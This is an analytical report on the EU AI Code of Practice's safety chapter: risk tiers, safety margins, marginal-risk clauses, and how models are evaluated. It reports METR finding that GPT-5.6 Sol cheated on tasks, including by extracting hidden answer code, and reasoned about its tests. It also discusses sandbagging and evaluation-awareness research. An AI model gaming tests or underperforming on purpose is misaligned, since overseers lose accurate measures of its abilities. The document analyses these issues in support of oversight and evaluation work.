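Suppose one model changes the political opinion of 1 in 100 people who discuss an election with it, and 20 million people do so. A second model is five times as persuasive but reaches only 500,000 people. The first changes 200,000 people's opinions and the second 25,000, yet a tier based only on persuasive ability would place the second model higher. The second model might still pose the greater risk if its users were all ministers or judges.

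Signatories have some room to deal with this. Their tiers must refer to capabilities but may also include estimates of risk or other suitable measures. Appendix 1.3 lists the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment as sources of risk, and signatories must consider what they have learned about these factors when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. But the chapter does not require tiers to include reach, so a provider whose user base grew tenfold could stay in the same tier for manipulation even though the possible harm had grown.

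The drafters also rewrote the definition. In the third draft, manipulation had to lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The final definition also covers distorted beliefs, so a provider need not wait for evidence that anyone acted differently. But the third draft included a stricter test. As a guide, it treated the risk as present unless the provider could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that a system built on the model could use the manipulative techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Few providers could have met that test for a fluent chatbot. The final text omits it, so much depends on what each signatory counts as "significantly enhancing" the ability to persuade. The Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the Code, discussed harmful manipulation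 on 27 March 2026.

Making the assessment of manipulation compulsory also weakens the case for leaving discrimination out. Older models can persuade and deceive, just as they can discriminate, but the drafters still put manipulation on the compulsory list because advanced models could make it considerably worse. The same reasoning could apply to discrimination if better models led employers and public authorities to hand over more decisions. The final definition of manipulation includes exploitation based on protected characteristics and damage to democratic processes, so it covers part of what the critics wanted on the list, but only when the harm comes about through manipulation.

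## Risk tiers and the decision whether a risk is acceptable

Once a provider has identified the systemic risks its model poses, Commitment 4 requires it to decide whether they are acceptable. The provider sets out its own risk acceptance criteria in its Framework, explains why they are adequate, applies them to the model and reports the outcome to the AI Office.

### From a scenario to an estimate

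The provider has to analyse a risk under Commitment 3 before it can judge whether the risk is acceptable. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, expert opinion and the abilities of rival models, and it tests the model itself. It uses both to build a risk model, which is an account of how the model's abilities could lead to harm. Measure 3.3 requires the risk model to build on the scenarios the provider wrote earlier and to use methods that are at least state of the art. The measure does not specify a method, but a common one is to break a scenario into steps and estimate how likely each step is.

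Take an invented example. A provider fears that criminals will use its model to shut down hospital computer systems and demand a ransom. It assumes that 40 groups a year try this, that 10% of them get past the model's safeguards, that the model finds a usable software flaw for 25% of those, and that 20% of the attacks that follow succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is:

40 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.2 per year

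An average of one attack every five years means about an 18% chance of at least one attack in a given year. If each attack does €50 million of damage, the expected damage is €10 million a year.

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the provider chooses the format. In the hospital example, the provider could report an annual probability of 10–30% and damage of €20–100 million. It could also place the risk in a grid as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or call it "moderate". Samwald and colleagues give examples of all three formats.

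The AI Office learns far more from the first format than from the last. If the safeguards stop only half of the groups instead of nine in ten, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.2 to 1 a year. A reviewer who has the calculation can see this dependence on the safeguards and ask for the evidence behind the 10%, but can't tell from the word "moderate" alone whether the provider considered it. The provider must also describe its risk modelling and justify its estimates in the Model Report, so the AI Office should receive some of the reasoning whichever format the provider uses.

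Numerical risk estimates are not always more accurate than verbal ones, though. Tests can show how often a model finds flaws in practice software, but nobody has good data on how many groups will attempt something that no group has yet done. For such risks, a largely made-up percentage is no better than "unlikely", and it may look more reliable than it is.

### What counts as a tier

The provider then compares its findings with its systemic risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must describe what the model can do, be measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

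The provider in the hospital example might write these tiers for cyber offence. They are also invented.

| Tier | Share of expert hacking tasks the model solves | What the provider must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | 50% | Monitoring, and filters that outside testers have tried and failed to break |
| 3 | 80% | All of the above, and access only for vetted security teams |

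A model that solves 38% of the tasks has reached tier 1 but not tier 2. Reaching a tier doesn't alone make the risk unacceptable. The provider has to describe in its Framework, at a high level, which safeguards it would need at each tier, and it can then argue that the risk is acceptable because those safeguards are in place. The provider could also make a tier an absolute stopping point by writing that no safeguard would be enough there, but Measure 4.1 doesn't require any tier to be one.

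Capabilities are a practical basis for tiers because evaluators can test them before release, before anyone has misused the model. Tiers must be measurable, which rules out one such as "the model gives substantial help to attackers" unless the provider also explains how it will measure help. But a provider can count exactly how many test tasks a model solves and still know little about how it would perform against a real hospital network, which may be larger, messier and better defended than the test. The provider therefore has to explain how test results relate to real-world performance when it justifies the tiers.

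Measure 4.1 requires a tier that the model has not yet reached. Without this requirement, a model could pass the highest tier, and further gains in capability would then trigger nothing. But the measure does not limit how far away the next tier may be, and a provider whose model reaches the highest tier can comply by adding a higher one. This is harmless if the old tier still triggers the safeguards that the provider promised. If the provider had said it would stop at the old tier, and then added a higher one so that it could continue, the tiers would no longer constrain it. The AI Office can at least notice such a change, because the provider must give it the full Framework and record in a changelog how and why each version differs from the last.

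Measure 4.1 also requires the provider to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. Suppose a provider finds a 2% annual chance of a serious event from each of the four specified systemic risks and considers 2% acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8%. The provider must explain how it decides whether that total is acceptable, but the measure doesn't specify how to combine the risks. A provider that has only rated each risk as "moderate" can't do this calculation, because it requires numerical estimates.

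### The safety margin

When a provider compares a measured score with a tier, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and accounts for three uncertainties. The sources of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, which is more likely if the evaluators did not bring out everything the model can do or if similar assessments have been inaccurate before. The safeguards may prove weaker than expected if people bypass or disable them, or if something subverts them.

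The following numbers, again invented, illustrate the effect. The model solves 38% of the expert tasks, and tier 2 begins at 50%. The provider allows 5 percentage points for measurement error, because the test contains a limited number of tasks. It allows 10 points for weak elicitation, since a determined attacker might give the model better tools or more attempts than the evaluators did. It adds 8 points for gains after release, which could come from further training or new software that people build around the model.

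38 + 5 + 10 + 8 = 61

The adjusted figure of 61% is above the 50% threshold for tier 2, so the provider treats the model as tier 2. The model therefore needs filters that outside testers have failed to break, even though its measured score was 12 points below the threshold.

Adding the three allowances may exaggerate the uncertainty, because errors rarely all point in the same direction. If the allowances described independent random errors, the usual way to combine them would be to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 14 points and an adjusted score of about 52%. The model still crosses the tier, but only just. Simple addition is easier to defend for the second and third allowances, because weak elicitation and later improvements both mean that the model can do more than the test showed, whereas measurement error can go either way.

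The size of the allowances matters more than the method of combining them. With allowances of 3, 5 and 3 points, the adjusted score would be 49% and the model would stay in tier 1. The provider could also keep the model in tier 1 by retaining all 23 points and setting the threshold for the next tier at 65%. The AI Office has to look at the threshold and the margin together, because a large margin provides little assurance if the threshold is too high for the model to be likely to reach it. Providers must give details of their margins in the Model Report, so the AI Office should have the information to do this.

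Samwald and colleagues list the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a factor to take into account, which provides one external check on the numbers. If the provider's previous model scored 15 points higher half a year after release than at release, an allowance of 8 points for later gains looks too small. This check improves as a provider builds up a record, but for a first model or a new kind of test, the provider has to rely almost entirely on judgement.

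The calculation leaves out uncertainty about safeguards because the 38% figure describes what the model can do without them. That uncertainty matters at the next step, when the provider argues that its filters make a tier 2 model acceptable. In the hospital example, the provider assumed that 10% of criminal groups would get past the safeguards. If it allows for new methods of attack and assumes 20% instead, the expected number of attacks doubles to 0.4 a year. The risk must still be acceptable at that higher rate for the margin to serve its purpose.

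Measure 4.1 doesn't require arithmetic like this. A provider could instead place its tiers lower, add safeguards before the model reaches a tier, or test again sooner. One of these may be better for risks such as loss of control, where a percentage score may not capture the danger, but these options are harder to compare between providers.

### Proceeding or holding back

The decision governs a model's development and use as well as its release. Under Measure 4.2, if the risks are not acceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, the provider must take appropriate measures before proceeding with any of the three. It must add safety or security mitigations, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable. It must also keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary".

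The provider in the example, whose model counts as tier 2 once the margin is added, might have no filters that would pass an outside test. It can delay the release until it has them or limit the model to customers it has checked. After either change it must repeat the analysis, because a new filter may have gaps and checked customers may lose control of their accounts. If the model is already on sale, the provider may have to withdraw it. It can do this if the model runs on its own servers but not if people have already downloaded the parameters, so a provider that plans an open release needs to be much surer of its decision beforehand.

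Use includes use inside the company. A developer may use a new model on its own software months before releasing it, and in that time someone might steal the parameters or the model might act in ways its operators cannot control. A rule that applied only to release would come too late to prevent such harms. The duty to hold back during development is harder to interpret, since a provider often reduces a risk by training the model further, for instance to refuse certain requests, and a complete halt to development would prevent that training. Measure 4.2 makes most sense if a provider may continue work that reduces the risk but must stop work that adds to it, although the text does not make this distinction.

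The duty is also weaker during development because of when the tests take place. A provider must complete the full process of identification, analysis and decision at least once before it places the model on the market, and again when certain later changes require an updated Model Report. During development, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute or a new stage of development. These need not meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations, but if the results are worrying, the provider must look more closely or start the full process early. The decision to keep training a model, or to let staff use it, may therefore rest on much weaker evidence than the decision to place it on the market.

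### Forecasting the next tier

Safeguards take time to build, so a provider that waits until a model has reached a tier may not have them ready. Measure 1.1 therefore requires the provider to estimate in its Framework, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

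A distribution is more useful for planning than a single date. Suppose the provider in the example estimates a 20% chance that it will have a tier 3 model within six months, 50% within a year and 80% within two years. It also needs nine months to set up a system for vetting security teams. Interpolating between the first two figures gives about a 35% chance that the model will arrive before the system is ready, even if work on the system begins immediately. A provider that reported only "about a year" might conclude that it had three months to spare.

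The measure allows providers to take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates produced jointly with other providers. Pooling helps because each company knows its own training plans but little about a rival's newest methods, and because individual errors partly cancel out in an average. It does not remove errors that all the forecasters share. If every company extrapolates from the same benchmark, and progress on that benchmark is about to speed up, they will all predict dates that are too late.

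An average can also hide the earliest date, which matters most. If three providers expect to reach a dangerous level in 6, 12 and 24 months, their average is 14 months, but the danger begins in 6. The AI Office would want to know that earliest date, while each provider needs a forecast for its own models to prepare its safeguards. A pooled estimate is therefore most useful as a check on an individual one. A provider that expects to reach the next tier two years after everyone else should be able to explain why.

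Signatories must use their best efforts to collect information for these forecasts after release, for instance by monitoring what people manage to do with the model. The forecasts are not binding, and in the chapter's recitals the signatories recognise that information about future developments is subject to change. But the AI Office can compare each forecast with what happened. If a provider repeatedly reaches tiers earlier than it predicted, it has underestimated its own progress, which is a reason to demand a larger safety margin for later gains.

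### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, each provider chooses its own risk tolerance and has to justify it. The commitment sets no maximum probability of a disaster and no capability level at which every provider must stop, so two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions and both be following the chapter.

The duty to justify is also partly circular. A provider must show that its criteria ensure risks are acceptable, but those criteria determine what "acceptable" means for that provider. Without an outside standard, a provider could choose a high risk tolerance, show that its model stays within it, and claim to have met the requirement. The text does provide some outside standards, though they are general. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of good data is a reason for more care. The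 AI Office could cite this principle, or the chapter's principle of interpretation by purpose, against a tolerance it thought reckless.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in a November opinion piece, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. In her view, providers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This claim is too strong when applied to signatories, which have to explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed, why they consider the risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop being valid. Her point about comparison is harder to answer. If one company measures cyber offence by the share of tasks solved and another by the time it saves an expert,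 the AI Office can't easily tell which accepts more risk. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling providers how to make them.

A regulator could go further and set a ceiling on risk that applies to every provider. The main argument for this is that a biological attack or a failure of the power grid would mostly harm people who are not the provider's shareholders or customers. The provider gains the revenue from a release but bears only part of the possible loss, so it has a reason to tolerate more risk than the public would. Competition makes this worse, because a careful provider loses business to a less careful one. Under a common ceiling, neither could gain an advantage by accepting more risk than the ceiling allows. Enforcement would also be simpler, because the AI Office would need to show that a model was above a stated level. Now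 it has to show that a provider's reasoning is inadequate, and the provider can always offer more reasoning.

Much of the case against a ceiling rests on the weakness of the estimates. Suppose the regulator allowed no more than 0.05 successful hospital attacks a year. The provider in the example estimates 0.2, well above the limit. But if it halves each of its three percentages, to 5%, 12.5% and 10%, the estimate falls to 0.025 and the model passes without having changed. A reviewer would struggle to prove that the new assumptions were wrong. Such a ceiling might therefore reward optimistic assumptions more than safe design.

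The regulator could avoid that problem by defining the ceiling in terms of capabilities, as providers define their tiers, but tests of capabilities go out of date quickly. Models may learn to solve the tasks in a public test without becoming equally good at the real activity, and a new kind of safeguard may make a previously unacceptable capability manageable. A provider can revise its Framework within weeks, while a public authority would probably have to consult before changing the ceiling. Companies with stricter limits might also relax them to match the official one.

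Adding such a ceiling to a voluntary code would also be hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that the Code creates no new obligations, because Article 55 contains none.

These objections don't all favour leaving the choice to providers. If nobody can estimate the chance of a hospital attack well enough to compare it with a public ceiling, the provider can't compare it with its own ceiling either. The objections do support caution about a single number that covers every model and every risk. They are weaker against common minimum rules, such as a standard test for each of the four specified systemic risks or a minimum margin to allow for weak elicitation. Providers would still set their own tolerance under such rules, but they would find it much harder to hide a high one.

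The AI Office can introduce such rules through guidance, without rewriting the Code, because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The chairs and vice-chairs, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, asked the AI Office to supplement the Code with guidance as new developments arise. The AI Office can also reject an individual provider's justification, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In that sense, there is already a limit to the risk a provider may accept, but providers will not know where it is until the AI Office publishes it or rejects a justification.

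Letting providers set their own risk tolerance was defensible in 2025, when CSET reported that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept. Regulators would have had little industry practice on which to base an official number. This justification weakens as providers submit more Frameworks and Model Reports, because the AI Office can then see which tolerances companies have found workable and ask companies with higher ones to explain why.

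### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies also tie how much risk they accept to what their competitors do. Under a marginal-risk clause, a provider judges its model by the risk it adds beyond what other available models already pose. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that these clauses apply when competitors start to push the frontier of capabilities by deploying unsafe models, and that the provider could then consider doing the same.

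There is some logic to such a clause. If a rival has published the parameters of a model that can plan an attack on a hospital, criminals can already download it, so a second company protects almost nobody by keeping an equally capable model off the market. The second company may also lose customers and income to the less careful firm, leaving it less money for safety research.

The argument is much weaker when the rival's model runs on the rival's own servers, because a supervisor can still have that model withdrawn or restricted. Once a second company has released a similar model, withdrawing the first achieves less, and each company can argue that its own model adds little risk because the other's is available. Two such models are also more dangerous than one, even if they are equally capable. If attackers have a 10% chance of breaking the safeguards on each and the safeguards fail independently,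 their chance of breaking at least one is 19%.

Repeated use of the clause can raise the overall level of risk without any provider adding much risk at once. Suppose every provider accepts a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. If each uses the full 10%, the first provider to invoke the clause raises the risk to 1.1 times the original level, the second to 1.21 times, and the eighth to 1.1⁸ times, which is more than double. No provider decided that twice the original risk was acceptable, and even one that would have refused to double it in a single release may have contributed to the increase.

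It is doubtful whether Measure 4.1 permits this kind of comparison. A signatory must determine whether "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. A provider could argue that this phrase covers only marginal risk, meaning harm that would not have happened without the model. A supervisor could answer that an attack carried out with a model stems from that model, whatever other tools the attacker might have used. The exemption in Commitment 6 for models weaker than a downloadable one does depend on what other companies have released, but it covers only security and compares the model only with others whose release cannot be reversed. Commitment 4 has no equivalent exemption, which suggests that the drafters did not intend a general one.

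The AI Office discussed marginal-risk clauses in Frameworks with signatories at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026 and published its report on 3 August, according to Digital Magazin, a German trade publication. According to Uuk's summary of that report, the AI Office held that providers could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards.

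Summaries of the meeting differ on what the clauses allow. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that a provider might change its safety approach in response to unsafe competitors, while CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that it might advance its models' capabilities. The difference matters for the tiers because a company that drops its filters for a tier 2 model has abandoned a safeguard it had promised. If it instead moves on to a tier 3 model and applies the tier 3 safeguards, it has taken on a more dangerous capability but kept to its Framework, and would hardly need a special clause.

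"Exceptional" is also hard to apply in this market. Companies regularly release models that are more capable than their rivals' latest ones, so a competitor's advance can't be exceptional in itself. For the limit to have any effect, the provider would also have to show that the rival's model really has the dangerous capability, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that no authority is likely to restrict it soon. If the model is open to the public, the provider may be able to test its capability and perhaps its safeguards. But the provider has no special knowledge of whether an authority will act, and the AI Office, which supervises many of the companies concerned, is better placed to judge that.

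Digital Magazin reports stricter conditions. It says a provider must document which competing model it uses as its reference and which checks it still carries out, and that the AI Office can reject the evidence in individual cases. Neither Uuk nor CADE mentions these details, so they may be the magazine's own interpretation. The magazine adds that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is actually less safe. Without one, a company that wants to relax its standard justifies this with its own assessment of the competitor's model.

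## Model evaluations as evidence about capabilities

A provider has to measure what a model can do before assigning it to a tier. Measure 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations for every systemic risk the provider has identified, and Appendix 3 sets the standard they must meet in the full assessment. The evaluations cover the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (such as the tools it can use) and its effects.

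The provider chooses the evaluation methods. Samwald and colleagues' examples include question sets, practical tasks, simulations, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a job with and without the model. Every provider must also include open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model for unexpected behaviour. A fixed set of questions rarely reveals such behaviour, because its writers test only for abilities they already have in mind.

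### What makes an evaluation rigorous

Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations to have three qualities. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. It has external validity if the result is a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside that setting. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

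Sample size is a routine part of internal validity, and it can determine whether an evaluation detects a capability at all. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice network on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 30 attempts all fail is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At the same success rate, a criminal who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. After 30 failures, evaluators can rule out (with 95% confidence) only success rates above roughly 10%. To rule out rates above 1%, they would need about 300 failures in a row.

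A larger sample does not improve external validity. Real networks may be better defended than the practice network, but some have old, badly maintained machines that make them easier to enter. The chapter's glossary suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real world and how varied it is. The AI Office can then see which differences exist, but not how much each one would change the score.

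Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more as tests extend from one model to several agents working together. The chapter requires external validity even though one of its own drafters doubts that the field can reliably achieve it.

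Appendix 3.4 requires an evaluation team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which a member might show with a PhD, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat its runs, engineers who can find bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score, and adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods.

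These requirements still leave many choices open, such as which tasks to use and how to score them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* offers providers advice on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and uplift studies, from design to documentation, but providers do not have to follow it.

### Low scores and weak elicitation

A model may look less capable than it is because of weak elicitation or because it recognizes the test. The test may also be too narrow and miss the part of the task the model is good at. If the test is too easy, the provider learns only that the model can do at least what the test requires.

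The chapter relies on open-ended testing and a duty to use methods appropriate to the risk to address the problem of narrow and easy tests. To address weak elicitation, Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that are at least state of the art. Evaluators might give the model more time to reason, connect it to other software or fine-tune it for the task. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the provider's risk scenario.

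If the scenario involves a criminal group with skilled programmers, typing questions into a chat window is not an adequate test. The evaluators would have to build the kind of tools the group could build and allow as many attempts as the group could make. A provider that writes scenarios only about lone beginners has a lower minimum to meet, although the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques limits how much it can gain.

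Evaluations must also match how customers are likely to use the model. If a provider plans to sell a model as an agent that browses the web and runs code, the provider has to test it with those tools. The European Commission cites this paragraph of the appendix as one of the provisions that require signatories to consider agentic use.

This is a demanding standard, but it can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Evaluators may have four weeks, while attackers can learn from each other and have as long as the model stays on sale. A provider has to allow for this in its safety margin.

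A provider can also add safeguards without first proving that a model has a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. This approach works well when tests are weak, but a provider that applied it to every risk would rarely have test results conclusive enough to leave the safeguards off, and the tiers would then matter much less.

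### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Evaluators can also get very different answers from the same test runs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success.

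In June 2026 METR (2026) applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
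|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours (95% confidence interval) |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours (95% confidence interval) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows how the gap can become so large. A model attempts ten tasks that each take an expert 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, which puts the model's horizon below 20 hours. Counting it as success raises the rate to 70% and puts the horizon above 20 hours. Discarding the four attempts leaves three successes out of six, or 50%, which puts the horizon at 20 hours. The effect is strong when there are few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took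 people eight hours or more.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the lowest figure with earlier results and found the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. If a signatory had set a tier at 50 hours, whether the model had reached it would depend only on the scoring rule.

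The chapter helps to expose this problem. It lists detailed inspection of trajectories, the step-by-step records of what a model did, as one way to show internal validity, and it requires the provider to describe its scoring in the Model Report. But Appendix 3 does not specify how to score an attempt in which the model cheated, and the right choice depends on the risk. METR's usual method of counting the attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do a software engineer's job. For cyber offence, a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown part of the skill that evaluators are looking for, so recording only a failure would understate the danger.

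METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable use of the available evidence, but the conclusion depended largely on information from the developer and on the assumption that this model followed the trend.

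### Models that recognise a test

Signatories must guard against deception in evaluations, including sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. To sandbag selectively, a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this awareness in six models whose parameters anyone can download. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on the two kinds of prompt. This gave them a direction that separated the two situations, which they used to sort real conversations from questions in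 an honesty benchmark.

The direction separated real conversations from benchmark questions better than chance in all six models. At each model's best layer, the area under the curve was above 0.7. This means the direction would put a randomly chosen real conversation and benchmark question in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models rarely showed in their answers that they suspected a test. The researchers collected 3,000 answers from each model and had another AI model rate how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of every model's answers got the lowest rating, zero. The internal signal for a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models it was no stronger than for a random direction. But when the researchers artificially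 strengthened the signal in four of the models, they could get those models to mention tests more often.

The experiment doesn't show that any of the models hid an ability. The models were fairly small, with at most 49 billion parameters, and benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style, which may account for some of the sorting. But the result does weaken the common check of reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) for mentions of a test. An evaluator who finds none can't conclude that the model took the situation to be real.

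Evaluations can also run into problems when a model says it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model said it was being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

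Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams access to activations and chains of thought where appropriate, so a signatory's evaluators could repeat this kind of analysis on its own models. But the chapter sets no level of awareness at which a result stops counting. Fine-tuning is a partial remedy for capability tests, because training a model hard on a task may reveal an ability it was holding back. It is much less useful for testing propensities, because training a model to resist or accept shutdown shows evaluators little about whether it would otherwise have resisted.

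### A laboratory trial with beginners

Human uplift studies avoid part of this difficulty because they measure what people achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

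The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks within eight weeks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but chance could explain that gap. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

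These models had scored well on biology benchmarks, sometimes better than experts. In the laboratory, however, they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A provider that treated the benchmark scores as a direct measure of danger would have overestimated how much the models helped beginners.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in successes to 2.6 times as many. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, less than half the time. The trial also tested beginners. Under Appendix 3.2, a provider whose scenario involves trained biologists would need different participants, who might get much more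 out of the same models.

Time is another obstacle. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, twice the chapter's example of 20 business days, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. A provider that releases a new model every few months can't run such a trial on each one before launch. It would have to rely on an older trial and argue that the new model is similar enough to the one tested, or use quicker tests that are less certain to reflect real laboratory work.

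### Independent external evaluators

Providers interpret most of these uncertain results themselves, and they have a financial stake in the answer. Appendix 3.5 therefore requires evaluations by qualified outsiders as well as the provider's own. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. It may also do so if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

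The second exception is sensible because the field has few evaluators, and a shortage could otherwise block every release. But the provider runs the search and judges the applicants, and the chapter doesn't specify how much more cautious a provider should be without the evaluation. A provider that offers low pay or little access might attract nobody and so gain an exemption. The duty to give evaluators adequate access, information and time offers some protection, if the AI Office examines the terms the provider offered as well as the result of the search.

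Evaluators must also be independent, which the glossary defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control in reaching their conclusions. This requirement is hard to meet in the present market. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many evaluators are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies they test. Some staff may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later.

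An evaluator can be paid by a provider without depending on it. If the provider pays it €1 million a year, the evaluator can afford to lose that client if its total income is €20 million, but probably not if it is €1.5 million. But the more strictly the AI Office defines independence, the fewer evaluators will qualify, and the easier it will be for a provider to say that it found no qualified evaluator.

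METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows another form of influence. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions because of it. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It is debatable whether a contract like this would meet the chapter's definition. METR was free to reach any conclusion, but OpenAI's right to keep some of them from the public gives the public less protection.

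The AI Office has started to define the requirements for independent external evaluators more closely. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) explains that they apply to evaluators that providers engage, while separate rules cover experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a system that would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the risk in question, have the skills to test for it and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

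Participants were positive overall but raised concerns, asked for clarification and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office calls the resulting report its current view, which may change as the field develops. A scoring system would make it harder for a provider to reject a good evaluator or hire a friendly one, especially if the AI Office published the scores.

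### Access after release

Measure 3.5 also provides for outside evaluation once a model is on the market. The signatory must offer an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its chains of thought where these exist, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for selecting them. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this measure too. CADE reports that at a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information from real-world use could complement the tests done before release.

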